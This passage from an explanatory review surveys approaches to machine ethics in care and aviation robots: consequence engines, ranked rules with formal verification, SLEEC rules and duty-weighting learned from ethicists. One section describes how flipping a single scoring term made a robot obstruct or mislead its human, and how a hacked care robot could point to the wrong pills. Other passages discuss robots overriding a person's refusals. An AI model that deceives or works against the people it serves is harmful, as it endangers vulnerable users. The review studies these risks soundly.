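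Four experiments tested the priority of the laws. When the human gave no order and was not at risk, the robot avoided the dangerous location. When the human ordered it to go there, it went. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot blocked the way, even though this took it closer to the danger than the human got. In the last experiment, the human ordered the robot to go to the safe location and then walked towards the dangerous one. The robot disobeyed until it had stopped the human, and then obeyed.

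Still, the laws are a poor guide for assistive robots. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues point out in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that the laws offer no way to choose when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. The laws also create a more everyday problem in care because they rank preventing harm above obedience. When the woman orders the robot to take her evening tablets away, the first law requires it to overrule her if it counts a missed dose as harm.

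Bremner and colleagues also used Asimov's laws only as an illustration, but they improved the ethical layer that applied them. Their Nao robot's layer could plan its own actions when those proposed by the controller were not good enough. It also kept a log of its reasoning, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so people could find out afterwards why the robot had acted as it did.

### Turning the robot against its user

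*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), from the same laboratory, presents one of the strongest arguments against the laboratory's own approach. It describes a person playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball. Vanderelst and Winfield staged a version with two Naos, one as the human and one as the assistant, and two large buttons on the floor, one correct and one incorrect. Only the assistant had information about which button was correct. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button, and its engine was programmed with the assumption that the human would always go where it pointed.

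At first, the robot scored each option by how well the human would do. If the human headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one. If the human was already going the right way, it left them alone.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the robot scored options by the result for itself. It went straight to the correct button and got in the human's way. In a third version, they put a minus sign in front of the human's score. Without gaining anything itself, the robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the human was already making a mistake.

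They describe the result as "hardly surprising", since a robot needs to understand what is good for someone to help them, and can use the same understanding to hurt them. They worry about manufacturers who exploit vulnerable customers, users or engineers who choose bad settings, and above all hackers. Fixed settings and encryption would help, but they doubt that these would stop a determined attacker.

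Winfield grew more doubtful about ethical robots over time. In an earlier blog post, *Ethical Robots: Some Technical and Ethical Challenges*, he concluded that their benefits far outweighed the hazards. The 2016 draft of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* still advocated building them, as long as laws and other forms of governance prevented misuse. The 2018 version ends with "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into robots on which people's safety depends.

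One reply is that someone can hack an ordinary robot too. Vanderelst and Winfield accept this, but they think an ethical robot is a much easier target because so much of its behaviour depends on a few rules. Their argument was more persuasive when few robots could predict what people would do. General-purpose AI models can now do so to some extent. A robot controlled by one would still have that ability if its designers left out the ethical rules, so omitting them would remove a safeguard and leave most of the danger.

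Designers can also build limits on speed and force outside the ethical layer, so that changing a score doesn't affect those limits. This would protect people from a violent robot but not from a deceptive one. A hacked care robot could point to the wrong bottle of pills without moving quickly or touching anyone.

### The values behind the scores

When Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether the 2014 robot was ethical at all, she gave a qualified yes, which he quotes in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015). She thinks any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't determine which action is right overall.

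The robot counts only the consequences its designers listed, using the weights they chose. Dennis and colleagues add the scores of everyone affected, to reduce the number of people harmed. A low-speed collision scores 4 and a probably fatal fall scores 10, so three collisions total 12, and the robot should let someone fall into the hole rather than bump into three people. Hardly anyone would agree with that choice. A designer could raise the score for the fall to 1,000, but would then be deciding that 250 low-speed collisions are as bad as one probably fatal fall.

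Designers also make ethical choices when they decide which actions the engine will compare. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the Nao's controller suggested only a few options, so ethical considerations had shaped the list before the engine scored it. The robot in the 2014 example collides with the person because the designers gave it only four ways to move. It might not have needed to touch her if it could have shouted a warning.

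Newer simulators can make some of the scores less arbitrary. *OopsieVerse* (2026) estimates the damage a robot does to household objects through impacts, crushing, heat and spilt water. A robot could use these estimates to predict that it is about to break a cup, but it would still need another way to decide whether the cup matters more than a bruise on its owner's arm.

Scoring one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up. Twenty reminders about tablets in an afternoon are a kind of bullying, even though each one is harmless on its own. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a system that judges a whole course of behaviour, and they name the consequence engine as one of its closest forerunners. The system adds up a robot's departures from its norms over time and corrects its actions as little as possible. So far they have supported this with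 mathematics and illustrative examples rather than trials with people.

One advantage of the scores is that people can read them. If a robot rates a collision at 4, a relative can say that this is too low for a woman with brittle bones, and a designer can change it.

### Predicting real people

The consequence engine's most impressive results come from a test of safety rather than rescue. For *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), Blum had a robot cross a small arena, set up as a corridor, while five others moved around in it. In 54 runs without the engine, the robot headed straight for the far end and dodged the others only at close range. It spent about 25% of its time with another robot within its 22 cm safety distance. With the engine, this fell to 2%, but the crossing took about 32 seconds instead of 20.

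But the engine's simulated robots ran exactly the same control code as the real ones, an advantage it would never have with people. The 2014 engine had less information and assumed that the proxy would continue in a straight line. A person may stop to answer the phone, or see a robot rushing towards them and step back into the hole. The 2014 rescues also relied on the proxy's habit of swerving, and a frail person might fall over instead.

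Looking further ahead does not solve this, because prediction errors grow with time and almost any action leads to some danger over a long enough period. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* warns that a robot looking too far ahead would find no safe action and be unable to act.

Since then, researchers have begun to replace hand-built simulators with world models, which are AI systems that learn from data how an environment changes. World models could capture much more of how people behave, but robots that rely on them can make a new kind of mistake. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that a robot searching for the best action may choose one whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so a dangerous action can look acceptable.

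*Physical AI* (2026) adds that a robot gets little protection from checking a plan against the same faulty model of its surroundings that it used to make the plan. If the model leaves out a child behind a curtain, both the plan and the safety check will miss the child. A separate sensor that stops the robot when something is close would help, at least for a robot that can stop safely. *Physical AI* also recommends comparing physical intervention with milder options, such as watching for longer, giving a warning or calling a person.

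A machine may also fail to use a good model well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), researchers let AI agents preview actions in a simulator, such as a robot arm picking up a cube, but the agents failed to make good use of it. Newer models may do better.

Prediction is easier in some of the other cases. Physics largely determines where a falling drone will land, although adding up the harm to the people below is a separate problem. The nurse robot needs only a rough forecast to determine that an untreated cardiac arrest is far worse than a few more minutes of thirst.

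### Refusals and privacy

Some harms are difficult to simulate. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation works for safety but is a poor way to find out whether an action threatens someone's autonomy. They also doubt that it could establish risks to privacy within a small group, such as a family and its health workers. A robot might correctly predict that a daughter will hear that her mother refused to take her tablets, but whether this is a betrayal depends on what the two of them have agreed.

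Designers can add a term for a person's wishes, as Vanderelst and Winfield did with their bonus for obeying an order. But the bonus was the same for every order, so an idle request counted as much as a considered refusal of treatment.

Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot helping someone who smokes at home. A simulator that scored only physical harm would rate taking the cigarettes away as less harmful. They suggest the robot check that the person knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke. They propose that separate parts of the robot's software gather evidence about safety, privacy and people's wishes, each in its own way, and that another part weigh the results. For the woman with the tablets, the simulator could estimate what a missed dose would do to her, but the robot would have to ask her whether she understands this and still doesn't want the tablets.

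## Following ranked rules that can be checked by logic

When a robot scores harms, enough of one kind can outweigh another, which is how three low-speed collisions outweighed a probably fatal fall. In the third view, designers prevent this by giving the robot rules in a fixed order of importance. They write the rules in a form that a computer can check, so they can find out before anyone is at risk whether the robot will follow them.

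### Ethical governors

An ethical governor is a separate software layer that blocks, ranks or replaces the actions a robot's ordinary controller generates. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed the first one for autonomous weapons, to keep them within the laws of war.

The governor turns information about the situation into logical statements. It then checks the proposed action against a list of prohibitions and obligations, and blocks the action if it would break any of them.

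Arkin later reused the design in health care, as Dennis and Fisher describe. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may miss signs of what they feel, and the care can suffer. The new governor monitors the patient and caregiver instead of a robot's plans. When it detects a cue such as a raised voice, it uses its rules to select a response, such as a spoken remark or a gesture. It has more time to reason than a robot trying to prevent an accident, and a badly timed remark usually does little damage.

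A veto helps only if an acceptable action remains. If landing anywhere within reach would break a rule, a governor that vetoed every landing would leave the failing drone to fall wherever it happened to be. In that case, the drone needs a way to determine which rule to break.

### An emergency landing

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) gave an unmanned aircraft an ethical policy, a list of principles ranked by how serious it is to break each one. Formally, a policy is a pair, Pol = ⟨E, ≥⟩, where E is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks them, with ties allowed. Each principle is written Eφ, meaning that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that breaking φ₁ is no worse than breaking φ₂. Every policy includes an empty principle that no plan can really break, so a harmless plan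 always ranks above a harmful one.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the earlier paper's main example, an emergency landing in which an aircraft has four possible landing places. Four principles rank harming people as the gravest thing the aircraft can do, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. The notation lists these from least to most grave, as property > aircraft > animals > people.

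| Landing place | Principle broken | When the aircraft may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Whenever it is available |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property | When there is no empty field |
| Field with power lines | Do not damage property | When there is no empty field |
| Field with people | Do not harm people | When nothing else is available |

If all four sites are available, the aircraft lands in the empty field. If that field is unavailable, it has to choose between the road and the field with power lines, which the policy ranks equally because both break the same principle. If the road is also unavailable, it lands in the field with power lines. It lands among people only when it has no other option.

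*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier version of the work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, avoided the tie with a longer list of principles. The agent first compared the worst breach in each plan. If these were equally bad, it compared the number of breaches at that level and then moved down the list. Both the road and the power-line field risked damage to important infrastructure, but the field also risked a collision with objects on the ground, so the agent chose the road.

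Neither version accounts for how likely or how large a harm is. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not to what degree. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting one person therefore counts the same as landing in the middle of a crowd.

This could mislead the drone that has lost a motor over a town. Suppose its planner marks the roof as a danger to people because someone might be inside the building. Landing on the roof then breaks the same most serious principle as landing in the park, where people are certainly walking, and it also damages property. Under the ranking, the drone should therefore head for the park. If the planner treats the building as empty, the drone heads for the roof. The choice depends on a yes-or-no label for danger to people, which is a matter of probability.

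The two-person rescue produces a different kind of tie. Whichever person the robot goes to, it allows the other to fall, so both plans break the same principle once. The policy therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, as the consequence engine did.

### Breaking a lesser rule

In normal flight, the aircraft follows plans that engineers have already checked against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. It uses its policy only when it has no suitable plan or when a plan has failed. It then gets new options from a separate planner, which lists the principles that each option might break.

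Dennis and colleagues developed their examples with a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one example, another aircraft approaches an unmanned aircraft head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner offers three options: turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule, while the other two options risk a collision with an aircraft. The agent therefore turns left, and when the other aircraft matches that turn, it returns to base.

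Most people would want a human pilot to break the turn-right rule here, but a governor that could only veto actions would have blocked this. However, the researchers wrote the planner's options and labels by hand for each example. The experiments therefore did not test a large part of the problem, which is working out during a real emergency that a field has people in it or that a turn risks a collision.

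### What model checking proves

Programmers usually test software by running it on examples, which can miss cases where it fails. In model checking, a computer works through every situation that a program could encounter, within stated limits, and looks for any where a chosen property fails.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) illustrates this with a robot told to stop if there is an obstacle and to follow a path if there is one. The obstacle and the path may each be present or absent, which makes four situations. The checker confirms that the robot tries to stop in every situation where it believes there is an obstacle. Real programs have many more situations, but the method is the same.

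Dennis lists three ways the researchers checked the aircraft. First, they replaced the planner with a component that generated plans at random, so that the checker covered every combination of broken principles. Second, they kept the landing places and their consequences fixed but varied which places were available, and found that the aircraft landed on the road only if there was no empty field. Third, they varied whether each plan succeeded. In the intruder example, each proof took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer and covered 54 states of the program.

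They proved that the agent breaks a principle only when every other available plan is at least as bad according to the policy. If all the other plans rank worse, the agent must choose the remaining one. The proof covers every case in the model, so it gives a stronger guarantee than any number of successful test flights could.

The guarantee is also narrow. According to the 2016 paper, the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If a camera mistakes a group of picnickers for bushes, the aircraft may land on them without contradicting the proof. In the grid version of the two-person rescue, where the hole sometimes blocked the robot's way, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that a person did not fall if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

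Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is the right one. A robot can pass the first check and fail the second. Researchers verified that the ethical layer of the Nao robot that used Asimov's laws applied them in the right order, but this is no reason to think that the laws are good. Dennis and Fisher also describe a smart home that applied its ethical theory correctly and therefore would not evacuate people from a fire.

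### Rules with exceptions

An ethical policy has a few general principles. Care robots also need more specific instructions about meals, doors, reminders and phone calls, and many of these have exceptions. SLEEC rules are designed for this purpose. They are named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms from which people derive them.

Each rule has a trigger and a response, and may have a time limit and exceptions that begin with "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a care home. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, unless the resident is undressed. In that case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

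A rule with "unless" leaves open what happens when the exception applies. If Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, she attends whenever she is elsewhere, but she might also join by video from Rome. Troquard and colleagues therefore pair each "unless" with an "in which case". They translate "do A unless B, in which case do C" as two statements: if B is false, do A, and if B is true, do C. Standard logic software can then work out what the robot ought to do from the rule and what the robot has sensed.

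*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) explains how people can write these rules, using the example of a home robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. First, the developers list what the robot can do and sense. A group that should include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users then chooses the principles that matter, such as respect for autonomy. For each principle, the group looks for something the robot can detect that could stand in for it. The robot can't detect autonomy, but it can ask whether the person agrees to a phone call and recognise the answer. The group writes rules from these substitutes, looks for problems and revises the rules, sometimes adding or removing one of the robot's abilities.

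One rule requires the robot in the example to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not agree, in which case it must not call for several minutes. Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Each rule is sensible by itself, but if the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the robot can't obey both.

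Software can find such conflicts automatically. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which would always leave the robot at least a minute to report the smoke. Alternatively, adding an exception for fires to the fall rule would better reflect why the call is justified, since a person who refuses help after a fall has not agreed to be left in a fire.

The tools also check for rules that are redundant, fail to prevent something the group wanted to prevent, or stop the robot from doing its job. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's consent changes to rule out tracking while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. Stopping the tracking would leave the patient unmonitored, so the controller gets stuck. Designers can use a checker to find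 this problem in advance, but they still have to decide whether consent or monitoring comes first.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes one of the checking tools, reports a trial with eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer and two engineers. They found it difficult and time-consuming to write requirements in the rule language, partly because the first version of the tool did not point out simple errors. The tool has since improved, but a care home is unlikely to have such a group available to revise the rules whenever a resident's needs change.

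### A rule for the refused tablets

For the woman who doesn't want her evening tablets, a first attempt might look like this:

> When she refuses her evening tablets, then accept her answer and tell the nurse within 30 minutes,
>
> unless she does not seem to know what the tablets are for, in which case explain them and ask once more,
>
> unless the robot has already explained them this evening, in which case stop asking and call the nurse within 5 minutes.

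The rule lets the robot ask again only once, which keeps it from pestering her but gives a forgetful person a chance to reconsider. But the rule is the same for a heart drug and a vitamin pill, so the obvious next step is to add "unless the dose is urgent, in which case call the nurse within 2 minutes".

Adding this at the end could be a serious mistake. In the logic of Troquard and colleagues, a robot reaches a later exception only if all the earlier ones apply. A woman who knew exactly what her heart drug was for and refused it would not meet the first exception, so the robot would never reach the one about urgent doses. The nurse might not hear for half an hour. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, any exception that applies is enough to displace the default. The same words could therefore make two robots behave differently. It is safer to write a separate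 rule:

> When the patient refuses a dose that the nurse has marked as urgent, then call the nurse within 2 minutes and tell the patient that the robot is doing so.

The two rules are compatible because the robot can accept her answer and still call the nurse. A conflict would arise if the home also had a rule against sharing medical information without consent and she asked the robot not to tell anyone. A checker would find it, and the home would have to resolve it with her and the nurse, preferably before the robot first offered her a tablet.

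The rule is easy to state because it leaves the hardest judgement to the robot's sensors and software. They must determine whether she knows what the tablets are for, and she may not want to explain herself to a machine.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A robot can still break rules that were checked beforehand. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a governor that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. They designed it for a humanoid in a rehabilitation centre that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet.

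The robot has nine rules. One covers requests for food outside mealtimes. The robot explains why the patient can't eat yet, but if their blood sugar is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. Another rule covers requests for a patient's medical data. The robot shares the data only if the patient has consented and the person asking has a right to see it. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why.

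The enforcer runs alongside the robot's ordinary software. One part monitors the sensors and converts their readings into the conditions used in the rules, so a temperature of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". A second part runs the rules to determine what the robot must do. A third turns these obligations into tasks, which take priority over whatever the robot had planned. People can change the rules while the robot is running, without rewriting the rest of its software.

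To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 situations by giving random values to the conditions, and worked out in advance what the robot should do in each. The enforcer gave the expected answer every time. After a change in conditions, the instruction reached the robot in 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Running the rules took less than two milliseconds of that time.

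The researchers also tried 110 invented sets of rules, some of them far larger. Running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but about 300 clauses still ran in under 300 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to reject rules in a care home.

The tests are weaker evidence about patients' welfare. The team simulated the situations, using a small wheeled robot in place of the humanoid. They demonstrated only one rule on a real humanoid, an Ari like the one in the EHAZOP trial, and that prototype could not yet handle time limits. Four academics, who had all published on SLEEC rules, reviewed the nine rules and improved several, but no patients or nurses took part.

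Under the exercise rule, the robot first encourages a patient who does too few repetitions. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on a screen how they would like to continue. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse, but only after those two steps. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not stop whenever someone lacked motivation, and they add that severe physical problems belong in the robot's ordinary programming. A nurse might still have questioned the rule, since a patient who stops because their knee hurts would first hear encouragement to carry on.

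### Why rules appeal

Anyone who reads the exercise rule can see this problem, which is one of the best arguments for writing rules down. A physiotherapist can ask for the order to change without knowing how to program. The same fault would be much harder to find in a system that had learned from thousands of recorded sessions when to encourage people.

Rules also make a robot easier to predict. Before using the robot, a care home can find out how the robot will respond if a resident refuses an urgent dose at night, and residents and relatives can object while there is still time to change that response.

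Rules help people find out why something went wrong. Dennis and Fisher observe that we put up with a satnav that doesn't explain an odd route, but are less likely to accept a machine that doesn't explain why it violated our privacy. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design in which a logic-based agent makes the main decisions and receives all the system's information. In their example, a rover inspects drums of nuclear waste. An operator could ask why it went to one point instead of another, and it would report the obstacle it had detected and the rule against collisions.

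An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go somewhere. The rover would simulate the instruction without moving and report the safety rule that stopped it. The same method would let a daughter ask a care robot why it had called the nurse about her mother, or let an inspector confirm that the robot would refuse to give a second dose. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, but the explanations it would need are easier to produce from explicit rules than from a neural network.

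### Situations nobody foresaw

The most serious objection is that people can write rules only for situations they foresee. Suppose a visitor gives the woman someone else's tablets. If this triggers no rule, the enforcer does nothing and the robot carries on. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in a set of rules can leave a robot behaving unethically with nothing to correct it.

Explicit ethical rules are most useful in settings where the people writing them are most likely to miss something. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, think it is clearly better to build machines whose moral choices designers can settle and assess in advance. They recommend explicit ethical reasoning for settings that are too complex or unpredictable for this.

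One reply is to use general principles such as "Do not harm people", which applies to landing places that nobody listed and to a visitor with the wrong tablets. Dennis and colleagues designed their ethical policy for emergencies in which the aircraft's usual plans have failed. But something still has to recognise what counts as harm in each setting. An aircraft that moves ten metres to the left does no harm in the air but may hit someone on the ground. The researchers therefore wrote a separate list of concerns for each phase of flight, and assumed that the designers knew all the phases. A general-purpose AI model could now do much of this recognition in unfamiliar settings, but the logical proof would not cover the model's mistakes.

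Another reply is to add a rule for situations that no other rule covers, such as calling a nurse whenever the robot detects one. This combines rules with the first view's reliance on people. It is sensible in a staffed care home, but it won't help the drone with twenty seconds of controlled flight left.

Calinescu and colleagues take the stricter view that developers should stop work on a robot if the group can't settle on a stable set of rules it can follow. They count stopping as a valid outcome of the process. This protects people from robots that nobody understands well enough, if the developers are willing to abandon a product they have paid for. It offers less protection against gaps that the group never noticed.

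Ranking also causes problems in expected situations. If respecting the woman's refusal ranks above protecting her health, the robot accepts her refusal of a heart drug as readily as her refusal of a vitamin pill, and if health ranks higher, it should overrule her about both. The separate rule for urgent doses avoids this, but only because a nurse has already judged, for each drug, how much danger justifies a call.

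## Weighing duties learned from ethicists' judgements

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no fixed ranking of duties could settle every case. He argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and that each one binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. For example, a person should usually keep a promise, but should break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. In the fourth view, a robot weighs such duties using a principle that a computer has learned from ethicists' judgements about particular cases.

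The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed this approach, largely for care robots. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) argue that theories built on a single absolute duty, such as producing the best consequences, all have exceptions. Ross's approach can combine a duty to do good with duties that don't depend on results, and a care robot needs both to look after people's health and respect their decisions. A care robot also works in a narrow setting, where the same few conflicts recur. Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to agree on how to resolve many of these conflicts, because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

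Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty is weightier. He thought this would be clear to a thoughtful person in each case, but that does not help a programmer. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons call this the "decision principle problem". To solve it, they borrow from John Rawls, who proposed generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and revising it until it agreed with intuition.

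### How GenEth learns a principle

Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a program that learns to weigh duties through a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, such as telling or not telling a nurse that a patient has refused a dose. The ethicist then lists the features that matter, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, and decides which action is better. GenEth turns each feature into a duty to increase or reduce it. Each action has a whole-number score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

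The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's and learns from the differences. With three duties, each case becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Dennis and Fisher explain that the principle divides this space into regions, each of which specifies which action is preferable.

GenEth starts with a principle that accepts every possible verdict, and tightens it only as far as the cases require. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not intervene. Intervening and not intervening differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, on which not intervening scores 2 points higher. GenEth therefore requires the preferable action to score no more than 1 point lower on autonomy than the alternative, which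 rules out the opposite verdict.

In the next case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the ethicist decides that the car should take control. Taking control scores 2 higher on staying in lane but 2 lower on autonomy, so the existing rule rejects the right answer. GenEth adds an alternative condition that makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane. It also tightens the existing rule, which would otherwise still accept the wrong answer.

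If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a wider range of scores.

The result is a set of thresholds rather than a weighted total like the consequence engine's. Anderson and Anderson had already proved that adding up the duties with fixed weights could not capture how they interact.

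### Two refused doses

For medication reminders, the scores run from −1 to 1 for preventing harm, from −2 to 2 for providing benefit, and from −1 to 1 for respecting autonomy. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the principle that GenEth learned. If Δ is the score for notifying someone minus the score for not notifying them, the robot should notify when:

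Δharm ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

Here a higher harm score means that the action prevents more harm. Suppose the woman refuses a vitamin pill one evening and a heart drug the next. Both times she understands what the tablet is for and doesn't want the nurse to know.

| Refused dose | Action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 |
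| | Do not notify | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| | Difference (Δ) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Heart drug | Notify | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| | Do not notify | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| | Difference (Δ) | 2 | 2 | −2 |

For the vitamin pill, the differences meet none of the three conditions, so the robot accepts her refusal. For the heart drug, the harm difference is 2, and the robot tells the nurse.

The verdict reverses once the harm difference reaches 1. If no harm is at stake, it reverses when the benefit difference rises from 2 to 3. It would also reverse for the vitamin pill if the autonomy difference were only −1, perhaps because she didn't much mind the nurse knowing.

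A single principle therefore treats the two tablets differently, which a fixed ranking of health and autonomy could not do. But the principle still ranks avoiding harm above autonomy, because even the patient's strongest objection cannot outweigh one degree of harm. Since harm has only three possible scores, a bad headache could count as much as a heart attack.

The scores can also change during the day. Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot called ETHEL reminding a man to take a medicine that makes him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he'll take it later, and ETHEL accepts this because only a small benefit is at stake. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the man will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When he ignores ETHEL, it explains the problem, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse.

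### The eldercare robot

The Andersons put an early version of the principle into a Nao, which they believed was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle. According to Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, an overseer, typically a doctor, tells the robot when a dose is due. The overseer also enters the most harm that missing the dose could do and how long that harm would take to occur, along with the most good that taking it could do and how long that good would take to be lost. The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes. It can walk to the patient, bring the medicine and give a reminder. It emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

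The doctor has already judged how serious a missed dose would be. The robot also treats the patient as a competent adult, so it cannot allow for someone who has forgotten what the tablets do.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a Nao robot that chooses among six actions using seven duties. The robot scores how each action meets each duty, and updates the scores from ten perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or a patient has refused medicine. The table gives the scores at a moment when reminding a patient would keep a commitment. It leaves out three duties for which every action scored 0: preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction, and preventing immobility.

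| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores for charging, reminding the patient and looking for a task each total −1. The learned principle breaks the tie, and the robot chooses to remind the patient. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes versions of the system in simulation and on a physical robot.

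### How often ethicists agree with GenEth

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who reject treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's. A majority agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the 28.

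The figure somewhat overstates GenEth's success. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, and the most sceptical agreed on 75% of the questions. GenEth had also learned from about 60% of the questions, so only about 11 tested whether its principles worked on new cases.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has rejected treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to use a machine for such a sensitive decision. But whether a robot should press the woman about her tablets is much the same question.

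### Fuzzy logic and weighted arguments

Two Italian projects have since tried other ways of weighing the duties involved when a patient refuses a dose. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, an illness rated 7 out of 10 might count as partly "medium" and partly "high" in severity.

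Their system rates the severity of the patient's illness and their mental condition from 0 to 10, and uses rules to turn these ratings into a risk of physical harm. At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately. For a gravely ill patient, the risk is medium if their mental condition is good and high if it is average or bad.

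Experts wrote the rules by hand and gave each a certainty factor, such as 0.9 for the rule to try again now when the risk is high. Dyoub and Lisi then compared the model with a reference drawn up with domain experts. The model had left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, so they added these. The revised model passed one of two numerical checks, scoring 0.72 where the experts wanted more than 0.7, but failed the other with a score of 0.64.

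In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) build on an earlier version of this system. They report that it rates a patient with a severe illness (90%) and reduced mental capacity (80%) as very high risk (95%).

They represent the dilemma as two arguments that attack each other. If the robot should act for the patient's good and the risk is high, it should give the medicine. If it should respect autonomy and the patient refuses, it should not. Without weights, the software finds two consistent positions and does not choose between them.

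Baldi and colleagues assign weights to the facts and deliberately leave the ethical principles unweighted. Each argument takes the weight of its weakest fact. In their example, the risk has a weight of 7 and the patient's reluctance has a weight of 9, so the system slightly favours not giving the medicine. A human operator can override this recommendation.

However, Baldi and colleagues assumed the 7 and the 9 for their example. The patient in the example has the same illness and mental capacity ratings as the patient the fuzzy system put at 95% risk. With that figure, the argument for giving the medicine would have weighed 9.5, and the recommendation would have reversed.

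The 9 also measures how reluctant the patient is, not how well they understand the decision, so a confused person who shouts would get more weight than a clear-headed person who politely says no. Neither system includes telling a nurse, the option that matters most in a care home.

### Surveys about deceiving people

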